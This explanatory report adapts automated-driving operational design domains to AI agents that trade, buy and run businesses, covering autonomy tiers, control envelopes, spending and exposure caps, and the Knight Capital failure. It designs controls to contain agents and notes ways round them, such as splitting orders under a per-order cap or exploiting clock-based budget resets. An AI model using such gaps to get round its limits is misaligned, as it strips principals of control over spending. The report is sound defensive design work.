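# Operational design domains for AI agents acting in markets and businesses

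## What an operational design domain is in automated driving

An operational design domain (ODD) is a statement of the conditions under which an automated system is designed, and claimed, to work safely. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer uses an ODD to state on which streets, at what hours and in what weather its car can drive itself. The manufacturer promises nothing about other conditions. Software now trades, sets prices, buys stock and runs small businesses with little supervision, which raises the question of whether someone could write a similar statement for it.

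An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human direction. In this report, an economic agent is an AI agent whose actions commit money, goods or contracts, though economists use the term for any person or firm that makes economic choices. The principal is the person or firm that the agent acts for and that bears the consequences. A counterparty is the other side of a trade, sale, payment or contract. Whether the operational design domain (ODD) can be applied to economic agents depends on what makes it work on roads.

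### The definition and an example

The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy of driving automation published by SAE International, an association of engineers. *J3016* defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions may concern geography, weather, time of day, or the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. An ODD is therefore a declaration by the people who built the system, and it may be wrong.

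The limits on Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco are a real example of an operational design domain. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave Cruise the state's first permit to carry paying passengers with no driver in the car. Cruise could run 30 electric cars on selected streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow. Carrier Management (2022) reported that the permitted area avoided downtown and that the cars had to keep off highways. Under the terms in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137*, they also would not cross active railway crossings. An observer could have checked most of these limits using a street map, the time and the weather.

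"Heavy" is the weak word in that list, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, is an attempt to do better. It is a scheme for writing domains so that two readers draw the same boundary. ISO sorts the attributes of a domain under three headings:

- Scenery elements are whatever has a fixed place: zones, road types, lanes, junctions, signs, surfaces. A drawbridge is scenery even though it opens, because it stays where it is.
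- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and, less obviously, data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself.

Cruise's limits on streets and railway crossings concern scenery, and its limits on fog and hail concern environmental conditions. Its speed cap applies to a dynamic element, the car. The operating hours are harder to classify because they determine the light and presumably also stood in for thin traffic. Unlike the other limits, the speed cap is something the car's own software can enforce, whereas software can at most detect fog.

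ISO asks for a measurable boundary on every attribute. If a system can handle only light rain, its domain should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour. One limit may depend on another. For example, a car's maximum speed may be 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain. Limits may also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Vague wording makes a domain larger, because a broad term includes everything under it. A manufacturer that lists a zone claims that its system can drive on every road in it unless the manufacturer names exceptions.

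Domains have become much broader since Cruise's. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types its service can reach, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It limits the cars to a mapped service area and excludes widespread snow or ice on the roadway. CPUC (2026) approved the passenger safety plan for the enlarged area in August. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather, so the limits in force at a given time can be tighter than the domain the regulator approved.

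### What the domain is not

ISO uses two more terms to distinguish an ODD from the place where the system works. The target operational domain is the set of real-world conditions in which someone intends to deploy the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. The ODD is part of the specification, so it does not change when hail begins to fall. Cruise's ODD, for example, excluded hail, although it can hail in San Francisco, where Cruise operated. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place of deployment. It concludes that the boundary must be defined objectively and that the system needs a built-in response for when it crosses that boundary.

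The ODD specifies where and when a system is designed to perform the driving task, and is separate from the task itself. The joint edition of the SAE text, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), describes the dynamic driving task as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. A car can perform the task badly inside its ODD because of a defect, or perform it well outside, possibly by luck.

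A test scenario is more specific than either. It combines one part of the domain, such as a motorway at dusk, with events and behaviour, such as a motorcyclist riding in the blind spot. Engineers use the ODD to decide which scenarios to build and to sort each one as inside, outside or on the boundary. ISO wants tests of all three kinds. Outside the boundary, the correct response may be for the system to refuse to engage.

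### Leaving the domain

Domain exit is the moment when actual conditions stop satisfying the ODD, whether or not anyone notices. SAE International is a little more lenient, in that a passing change need not count as an exit, because the system determines when a change calls for a response. In one of its examples, a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines meets a short stretch of faded paint and continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead until the lines return. When the lines later fade for longer, the feature asks the human to take over. This is sensible engineering, but it makes an exit harder for an outsider to verify, because the boundary depends partly on the system's own thresholds. ISO's approach of writing a duration into the limit gives the same tolerance, and an investigator could still establish from the records whether the car had left its domain.

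When a domain exit or a failure means that normal operation can't continue, a person or the system itself takes over, which is called the fallback. At Level 3 of SAE's scale, a human performs the fallback, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals the human to take over. At Level 4, the system must be able to perform the fallback alone. ISO and SAE International treat driving and fallback as separate capabilities, and a system may have one without the other. They also allow a car to operate briefly outside its ODD while it performs the fallback, so the fallback has to work even in conditions where nobody has claimed that ordinary driving works.

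The fallback aims for what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane, pull off the road and park, or drive itself back to a depot. The more general term is a safe state, a condition of tolerable risk that the fallback tries to reach. It is harder to say what a safe state could be for a firm with open trades. When a boundary is approaching, ISO also allows the system to hand over to a standby human or continue in a degraded mode with reduced performance. All of these responses take time, so ISO calls for monitoring that forecasts an exit rather than only recording it.

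### Levels 4 and 5

SAE's scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 a human drives with assistance. At Level 3 the system drives and a human stands by. At Levels 4 and 5 the system both drives and performs the fallback, and no one is expected to respond to a call for help. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) describes Level 4 performance as "ODD-specific" and Level 5 performance as "unconditional".

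Levels 1 to 3 also have limited domains, but a human makes up for the limits. At Level 4 no human does, so the domain matters much more. You also can't tell much about what a system can do from its level alone. A shuttle confined to one campus and a taxi that serves half a state may both be at Level 4, which is why SAE pairs a level with an ODD in what it calls a usage specification. Even Level 5 is limited in a sense, since it covers only the on-road conditions that a human driver could manage. A system with Waymo's present domain would not reach Level 5 because of its map and ice restrictions.

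### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. UL 4600, a standard from the standards body UL (2023), covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Such a case consists of claims, the reasoning that connects them, and the supporting evidence. The claims cover the vehicle and everything else its safety relies on, such as maps or a remote route planner.

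The ODD defines the setting in which the car is claimed to be safe. Without one, the claim would be that the car is safe anywhere, which no finite programme of tests could support. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* makes this point and adds that the safety argument is incomplete until the manufacturer has also shown that the system will not leave its ODD. Under guidance from the University of York, developers need to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions, York advises that they may need to restrict the conditions further.

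Restriction has a price, though. Under UL 4600 a manufacturer that excludes a hazard from the ODD takes on a duty to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. UL's example is snow. A manufacturer may leave snow out of the domain, but snow that nobody forecast can still fall in the middle of a trip. So the safety case has to argue that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow, and has to show with evidence that snow is rare enough in that city for the added risk of occasional in-lane stops to be acceptable. The second half of the argument is about the city's climate and not about the car. The same vehicle with the same ODD could have a sound safety case in one place and a poor one somewhere snowier. (How much risk society should accept is a question that UL leaves outside the standard.)

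### Four assumptions

All of this depends on facts about roads that the standards mostly take for granted and do not list. Four of these assumptions seem to matter most, and the test of any ODD for an economic agent is whether they hold there too.

1. The designer can list the relevant conditions. ISO's taxonomy fits into 29 pages, and users may add attributes where it falls short. ISO admits that no list will be complete, so the assumption is only that the list captures most of what matters and that the fallback can deal with the remainder.

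2. The system, or someone watching over it, can observe those conditions in time. The edge of a service area is on the map before the trip starts, and cameras can pick up thickening fog while the car still has room to slow down. If a condition shows itself only after the harm, writing it into the ODD achieves little.

3. The conditions do not depend much on the vehicle's own behaviour. A robotaxi that slows down in fog does not change the fog. Traffic is a partial exception, because other drivers do react to a hesitant car, but one car seldom turns a quiet street into a different kind of street. Of the four this is the assumption that the standards come least close to stating, perhaps because road engineers have rarely had reason to doubt it.

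4. The vehicle can reach a safe state by stopping. Much of the danger of a car lies in its motion, so a halt removes most of the risk at once, and a parked car can usually wait for help without its position getting worse. UL's in-lane stop in the snow shows that this is a matter of degree even on roads: the halt carries a risk of its own, and the manufacturer has to argue that the risk is small.

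## What an operational design domain states for an economic agent

An economic agent's ODD has to state what the agent may do as well as the circumstances in which it may do it. A robotaxi has one job, so its ODD mostly has to state where and when it can do it. But an economic agent may be able to buy steel, sell shares, issue refunds and sign a lease through the same few software tools.

An economic agent's ODD is the set of combinations of action and circumstances for which someone claims that the agent works acceptably. Formally, it is a subset of Actions × States, where an action includes its size and counterparty, and a state is a state of the world. For example, an order for €15,000 of steel could be inside the domain in a month when prices are steady and outside it in a month when they jump. Using pairs of actions and states lets one limit depend on another, much as ISO allows a car's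 maximum speed to depend on rain. Someone, usually the principal or the vendor, has to be responsible for the claim, and the claim has to expire because models, tools and markets change.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, arguing that without one, the people who deploy a system cannot tell under which constraints it stops behaving as intended. The proposal leaves each field to decide what its ODDs should contain. MLCommons, a non-profit known for AI benchmarks, has made the fullest attempt to do this for finance.

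### The MLCommons draft

MLCommons circulated its working draft for comment in September 2026. The first author, Mike Hsu, used to run the agency that supervises national banks in the United States. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want a bank to be able to make one testable claim about each agent it deploys, namely that the agent works reliably inside a stated boundary. They write the boundary of a deployment D as

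S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is the autonomy tier, O is the ODD, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C is the control envelope, the layers of containment around the agent. A deployment is a particular combination of model version, tools, credentials and settings. A model with read-only access and the same model with payment credentials are two different deployments, and each needs its own claim.

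The tiers are based on SAE's levels of driving automation. An agent's tier depends only on what it does and who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but cannot act | Nobody needs to, since a person does the task | Drafts a summary of an earnings call |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, at a person's request | The person, continuously | Drafts an email to a client about a fee |
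| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each entry |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside the envelope | The system, which moves to a safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Declines card payments that look fraudulent |

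A further label, U, marks an agent whose envelope, fallback or action boundaries nobody has specified. The scale has no equivalent of SAE's Level 5, because even a T4 agent works inside a bounded envelope.

Hsu and colleagues class an agent as T3, whatever its settings, if the logs show that staff approve its proposals by reflex, so a bank cannot reach T2 just by adding an approval button. They suggest testing reviewers with harmless but wrong proposals, which the software blocks from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

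An operational design domain for an economic agent states the agent's use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. An agent deployed to write market research, for example, should refuse an instruction to handle margin calls, which require clients to post more collateral when their positions lose value, because that task is outside its domain.

The permitted actions (A⁺) and prohibited actions (A⁻) draw on twelve classes of action, graded mainly by how hard each is to undo. One worked example is an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. It may read case data, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report with the regulator. Listing prohibited actions is useful even if software refuses everything outside A⁺, because testers can see which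 actions to try to provoke and readers can see which dangers the bank considered.

C covers controls such as narrow credentials, approval gates, logs, rollback, and caps on the value and speed of transactions. The draft's catalogue lists 55 such controls.

Each part of the tuple is a claim that testing can show to be false. The claim about tier is false if the approvals are a formality, and the claim about domain is false if the agent keeps operating after leaving it. The claim about actions is false if the agent's credentials permit any action outside A⁺. The claim about controls is false if a documented control is missing from the running system.

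Hsu and colleagues borrow the operational design domain from driving, but they argue that a single axis of operating conditions is not enough for agents, which can do far more than carry passengers between two points. This seems right. "Retail banking in Singapore" describes a setting but doesn't specify whether the agent reads balances or wires money. Judged on actions alone, they point out, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although a scale of autonomy would rank the two the other way round.

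In the draft, the ODD is only one part of the boundary, and spending caps belong to the control envelope. The wider definition given above includes O, both lists of actions, and the caps. The difference in wording matters little, because under the draft the claim lapses if the agent operates outside any element of S(D). Hsu and colleagues set out levels of assurance and rules for invalidating a claim, but they have not yet reported results from real deployments.

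### The domain as a set of world states

The draft's description of an ODD does not mention the state of the market. A firm could include it under "operational scope", and the draft does call for an agent to recognise a state outside its assessed domain. Under a literal reading, though, an agent cleared to execute share orders for pension funds in one country would still be inside its ODD during a crash, because its use case, customers and jurisdiction would not have changed.

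*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified subset, W_ODD ⊆ W, where W is the set of all states that an agent could reach during deployment. It describes a state along five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as time of day and crowding), the rules on authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. In its example of a care-home robot, one room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. A poorly lit corridor is still inside the domain, provided that the robot keeps below a set speed.

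The software cannot observe the true state directly, so it computes an estimate, ŵ, and checks whether ŵ lies in the operational design domain, W_ODD. The verdict is yes or no, and it can be wrong about the true state if the estimate is inaccurate. The same estimate always produces the same verdict, so an auditor can reproduce the decision. The software accounts for uncertainty earlier, when it calculates the probability that the true state lies outside the domain and uses that probability to choose safety margins.

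Being inside the domain does not determine how much freedom the agent gets. Bensalem and colleagues add an autonomy envelope, E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H), where L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. All three can shrink as conditions worsen. In the MLCommons draft, by contrast, the tier and the permitted actions stay fixed while the claim is valid.

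The two proposals fit together fairly well, because the draft's O lacks a set of market states and the other proposal supplies one. The definition carries over easily to markets, with spreads, volumes and delivery times replacing rooms and corridors, but the measurement is harder. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to keep a guarantee when conditions drift from those under which the domain was certified. Conditions may drift faster in a market than in a care home, where they change slowly.

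### Capability, authority, tests and risk limits

An ODD is distinct from what the agent can technically do, what it is authorised to do, how it has been tested, and how much its principal is willing to lose. These are easy to confuse with the ODD, but any of them can change while the ODD stays the same.

An agent's technical capabilities depend on its model and tools. Suppose a share-trading agent uses a broker's login that also permits trades in options. Trading options is within its capability but outside its ODD if nobody claims that it trades them well. The gap between capability and ODD is widest for an agent that controls an ordinary web browser, since it can attempt almost anything a person could do online.

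A principal gives an agent authority through a mandate, a recorded grant of power with limits and an expiry date. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the authority of a bank's customer-service agent is the overlap between what the customer authorised, what the bank's representative may do and what the task requires. None of these concerns the agent's competence, so a principal may authorise an agent to trade outside its ODD and accept the risk, and a finance department may freeze spending while the purchasing agent is still well inside its ODD. Bensalem and colleagues blur the distinction between authority and the ODD by making authorisation rules part of the domain. That may suit a robot, which has to stop either way, but for an economic agent, a withdrawn permission needs a different remedy from a disorderly market.

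Tests only sample the domain, so they can miss something important. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial of an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a UN sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Such names were presumably central to the agent's domain, so the 27 correct results gave little evidence about how it would perform in a large part of that domain.

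*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it currently applies. A trading agent's good record in calm markets is still accurate after a crash begins, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade. The model, strategy and credentials have not changed, but the assumptions about volatility (how much prices swing) and liquidity (how easily one can trade without moving the price) no longer hold. Under Shajari's scheme, the software would then reduce the agent's position limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. The published tests used a simulated broker, so they show that the software can apply such rules, but not whether anyone can choose the right ones.

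Risk limits set how much loss the principal will bear. If share prices fall, an agent can exceed its daily loss limit even in the market it was designed for. It can also make a profit in conditions it was not designed for, and a firm that monitors only losses would not notice. A cap on order size often both limits losses and keeps the agent to order sizes for which its designer has evidence.

### Action limits and condition limits

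An action limit restricts what the agent may do, and software can check it before the action takes effect. A condition limit restricts the circumstances in which the agent may act, which people or software can only observe or estimate. For Cruise's robotaxis, the speed cap was an action limit and the exclusion of heavy fog was a condition limit.

Action limits and condition limits fail differently. If an agent with a cap of €20,000 per order tries to spend €25,000, the software refuses the order and the agent stays inside its domain. An action limit fails only if the check is faulty or the limit doesn't achieve its purpose, for example because the agent splits the purchase into two orders of €12,500. A condition limit can be crossed while the agent does nothing, for example when prices move. The firm finds out only when it measures the condition, which may be too late, and refusing further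 orders does not cancel the ones already placed.

Official guidance focuses mainly on action limits. Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive framework for firms deploying agents. *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that compliance is voluntary but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

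The first of the four tasks in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is to "assess and bound the risks upfront". Before deployment, a firm should decide whether the task suits an agent at all, considering among other things how much error the business can tolerate and whether the agent's actions are reversible. It should then limit the agent's tools and systems, its autonomy, and the area it can affect if it malfunctions. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the firm should remove its access to the tool. This is good advice, but all three kinds of limit apply to the agent and none to the state of the market. (Singapore's central bank has since published a separate paper on runtime safeguards in finance, known as SAFR.)

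Tuan and Sanyal's own scheme has the same emphasis. Their "operational envelope" consists of permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and a level of autonomy. The safety rules in their example govern the agent's conduct (for instance, it must always verify identity before giving access to an account), although such rules could also refer to market conditions.

Action limits are appealing because software can enforce them, but a firm that writes only action limits implicitly claims that its agent works under all conditions. A carmaker makes the same kind of claim when it lists a zone without exceptions, which implies that its cars can handle every road there. If a firm gives its purchasing agent only a cap and a list of suppliers, it is claiming that the agent buys sensibly even in a shortage, a price spike or a trade war.

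### Two running examples

The first example is a purchasing agent for a mid-sized pump manufacturer. The figures in both examples are invented. An allowlist is a list of permitted counterparties, products or actions, and the software blocks everything else.

| Subject | Limit for the purchasing agent | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparties | 60 suppliers on an allowlist | Action limit |
| Goods | Steel bar, bearings, fasteners and packaging | Action limit |
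| Sizes | Up to €20,000 an order and €150,000 a week | Action limit |
| Tasks | Request quotes, place orders and chase deliveries; no new suppliers and no contract longer than 90 days | Action limit |
| Market conditions: prices | A published steel price index has moved by less than 10% in 30 days | Condition limit |
| Market conditions: supply | The usual suppliers are delivering within eight weeks | Condition limit |
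| Expiry | After six months, or at any change of model or tools | Action limit |

The second is an agent that executes share orders for a fund manager. A human portfolio manager decides what to buy or sell, and the agent splits each order into smaller ones and chooses when and where to send them.

| Subject | Limit for the share-execution agent | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparties | Three named brokers | Action limit |
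| Assets | Shares in one index of large companies; no derivatives | Action limit |
| Sizes | Up to €50,000 an order and €2 million a day | Action limit |
| Tasks | Split, time and route orders from the portfolio manager; no trades on its own initiative | Action limit |
| Market conditions: liquidity | The gap between the best buying and selling prices is below 0.2% | Condition limit |
| Market conditions: volatility | Price swings in the past half hour are less than twice their usual size | Condition limit |
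| Market conditions: data | The latest price is no more than one second old | Condition limit |
| Expiry | At the end of the trading day | Action limit |

The purchasing agent would probably be at T3 on the MLCommons scale, since it handles whole orders and can ask a buyer for help. The execution agent would have to be at T4 if it sends orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

Expiry is the least obvious limit to classify, because time is part of the world. In practice it works as an action limit, since software can reliably check the time before every order.

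Some condition limits are harder to observe than others. The execution agent can read the age of a price directly and measure the gap between prices from live quotes, but the steel index comes out with a delay. Delivery times are even harder to observe, because the manufacturer may not learn that a supplier has slowed down until the eight weeks have passed and the bearings have not arrived. By then the agent may have placed another two months of orders with the same supplier.

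Some useful limits combine the two kinds. The fund manager might cap the agent at 10% of the day's trading in any share. Software can measure the agent's orders exactly, but it can only estimate the day's total before trading ends. The manufacturer might replace the 10% cut-off with a lower spending cap, like the care robot's lower speed in the dim corridor. The agent could then still place orders of up to €5,000 when steel prices are moving fast.

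### Open sets and open platforms

Both examples resemble entries on the MLCommons list of possible uses, under "execution and algorithm selection" and "procurement and third-party review". The list has 52 candidates in finance, and Hsu and colleagues call it preliminary. The tiers and the classes of action are short, fixed scales, but they describe the ODD as an open set. Each use also varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. They conclude that a standard can fix the form of an ODD, but that institutions have to write the contents of each one individually. They add that outside finance, experts in each field would have to work out the details. The pump manufacturer could therefore reuse little more than the headings.

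Writing domains by hand may not scale. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes this point about complex systems in general and proposes a method for deriving the ODD from data. For the execution agent, such a method could replace guesses like "twice their usual size" with a boundary around the conditions in its records. Those records would cover only past markets, so the boundary would be cautious, but they would provide no evidence about conditions outside it.

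The draft acknowledges a more awkward difficulty with platforms on which staff build their own agents. It cites a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, and Stripe's platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. The domain of such a platform is "open by construction", because the tools vary from session to session and the population of agents keeps changing. A single claim for the whole platform would be too broad to constrain anything. Similarly, firms with many legacy systems may be unable to list every tool that an agent can reach, and without that list nobody can verify A⁺.

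For platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose a ceiling that applies to every session. No agent may exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated gate, software makes certain kinds of action unavailable, and no session can reach data outside its authorised context. This is a strong claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. But the ceiling contains only action limits, so any condition limits have to come from each agent's separate profile. They expect software to generate the most basic profiles largely automatically, from the platform's record of how each agent is configured. That record can list an agent's tools and permissions, but it will not contain a limit on steel prices unless someone has written one.

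## Limits on transaction size, frequency and total exposure

Limits on money are the easiest action limits to enforce, because software only has to refuse any order that exceeds a cap or would push the running total over a second cap. The check should run somewhere the agent can't alter, such as the payment system or a broker's gateway.

Such limits guarantee only a ceiling on losses. An agent that may spend $2,000 a day can waste all of it every day without breaking a limit. How reliable the ceiling is depends on which quantity the business has capped.

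### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | Loss it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | The value of one order | Many orders just under the cap |
| Cap on rate | The number of orders in a minute or an hour | A long run of bad orders while nobody is watching |
| Budget per period | The total value of orders in a day or a week | The same loss again in the next period |
| Position limit | How much the agent may hold at one time | Repeated buying and selling that loses a little each time |
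| Cap on outstanding commitments | Orders sent and contracts signed but not yet completed | Losses on goods already delivered and assets already held |

An agent can stay within its position limit and still lose a lot of money through repeated trading. Suppose a trading agent may hold at most €100,000 of shares, and it buys and sells that amount 20 times an hour. If the buying price is 0.2% above the selling price, it loses €200 on each round trip and €32,000 in an eight-hour day, without ever exceeding its limit.

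A position limit fails if it counts only completed trades. An agent that holds nothing could send ten orders of €100,000 before a broker fills the first, and each would pass the limit check. Exposure is the amount the principal stands to lose from existing positions and commitments, so an exposure limit has to count both.

Hsu and colleagues list "session budgets" among the controls in the MLCommons draft. These budgets belong to the software that runs the agent. The agent also needs a daily budget if it or a scheduling program can start another session.

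### How much an agent can lose before someone stops it

A cap on value and a cap on rate together give a simple bound. Let c be the most the agent may spend on one order, r the most orders it may place per minute, and t the number of minutes between the first bad order and the halt. Let λ be the largest loss per unit of order value, so that λ = 1 if the principal can lose everything it paid. In t minutes the agent can place at most r × t orders, which are worth at most c × r × t. The loss L therefore satisfies

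L ≤ c × r × λ × t

Suppose the pump manufacturer has an American workshop, where a second agent buys supplies. The agent may spend up to $500 per purchase and make up to 40 purchases an hour. One evening it malfunctions just as the staff leave, and nobody checks it for 12 hours. It can make 480 purchases in that time and spend $240,000. If the goods are useless and the suppliers refuse returns, the firm loses all of it. If the suppliers take everything back for a 15% fee, λ is 0.15 and the loss is at most $36,000.

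If the firm also sets a budget of $2,000 a day, the agent has to stop after four purchases of $500. It can then lose at most $2,000, whether the staff come back after one hour or twelve. The main advantage of a budget is that this maximum doesn't depend on t. The firm chooses c and r in advance, but t depends on how quickly someone notices the problem, decides that it is serious and stops the agent.

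The agent can exceed these limits if the software counts by calendar day or clock hour. If the daily budget resets at midnight, the agent can spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. If the purchase count resets on the hour, the agent can make 40 purchases at 9:59 and 40 more at 10:00. Counting spending over the past 24 hours and purchases over the past 60 minutes closes both gaps.

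The bound also covers only losses from what the agent buys. If the workshop runs out of a seal because the agent has used up its budget, the idle machines may cost more than $2,000. No spending cap limits that loss, and a tight one may even cause it.

### Caps on cards and other means of payment

A firm can build these limits into the means of payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), a payments trade press article, argues that an agent needs permission to spend rather than money of its own. In this arrangement, the firm's treasury keeps the cash in one place and authorizes the software to create approved obligations. A control layer sets the limits, permitted counterparties, purpose and payment method (virtual card, bank transfer or stablecoin).

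A virtual card is a card number that a bank or card company issues for a particular use. The workshop agent's card could have limits of $500 per charge and $2,000 per day. The issuer would decline any charge that exceeded either limit, even if the agent's own software had failed.

A card's spending limit covers only what the agent pays by card. If a supplier ships goods now and sends an invoice in 30 days, the card issuer never sees the purchase. The firm needs a separate cap on purchase orders and has to subtract both card payments and open orders from the same budget.

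### Obligations that cost more than the cash paid

The bound works for the workshop agent because a buyer who pays cash for supplies can rarely lose much more than the price. Many other transactions can cost far more than the cash that changes hands on the day, and some bring cash in:

- **Leverage.** An agent puts down a deposit of $10,000 and borrows the rest to hold $100,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the principal loses $20,000, twice the deposit.
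- **Short positions.** An agent borrows 100 shares and sells them for $50 each, planning to buy them back later for less. The principal receives $5,000. If the price rises to $200, buying them back costs $20,000, and there is no highest price at which the loss stops growing.
- **Sold options.** For $200, an agent sells someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50 each. If the price reaches $90, the principal loses $3,800 after counting the fee.
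- **Warranties.** A selling agent adds a free five-year warranty to 1,000 pumps, and a repair costs $400. If 3% of the pumps fail, the warranty costs $12,000. If the whole batch is faulty, it costs $400,000.
- **Long contracts.** An agent signs a 36-month lease at $3,000 a month. The first payment passes a cap of $5,000, although the commitment is $108,000.

The software should count the lease and the warranty at their worst-case cost instead of the cash paid. The lease then uses up $108,000 of the agent's limit on the day the agent signs it. The warranty uses up an amount equal to the cost of repairing every pump, unless the contract caps the firm's liability at a lower amount. The software should count the full $100,000 for the shares bought with borrowed money.

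The possible loss on a short position or a sold call option is unlimited unless the principal already owns the shares. A firm can cap the loss it would suffer if the price doubled, but the price may more than double. This cap relies on a guess about how far the price will rise, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a spending cap. The firm can instead exclude these products from the agent's domain.

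### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The software did not use AI, but the case shows the danger of having limits that nobody has connected to the orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

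Knight's router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The router still contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares the routine had already traded, and did not retest the routine. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

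When the flagged orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

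An average execution was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few of them. Limits on the total would have worked, but Knight had not made them effective:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that blocked further orders. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to the software that sent orders.
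- Some trading groups had position limits, which ignored outstanding orders.
- The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching it. It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those run Power Peg too.

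Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If software had enforced the $2 million limit and the positions had lost value at the same rate, Knight would have lost about $140,000. Even that is probably too high, since Knight's own orders helped move prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. So λ can grow with the size of the mistake.

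### What regulators require before an order reaches the market

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

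Under *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders of the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so neither a fund manager whose AI agent trades through the broker nor the agent itself can loosen them. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

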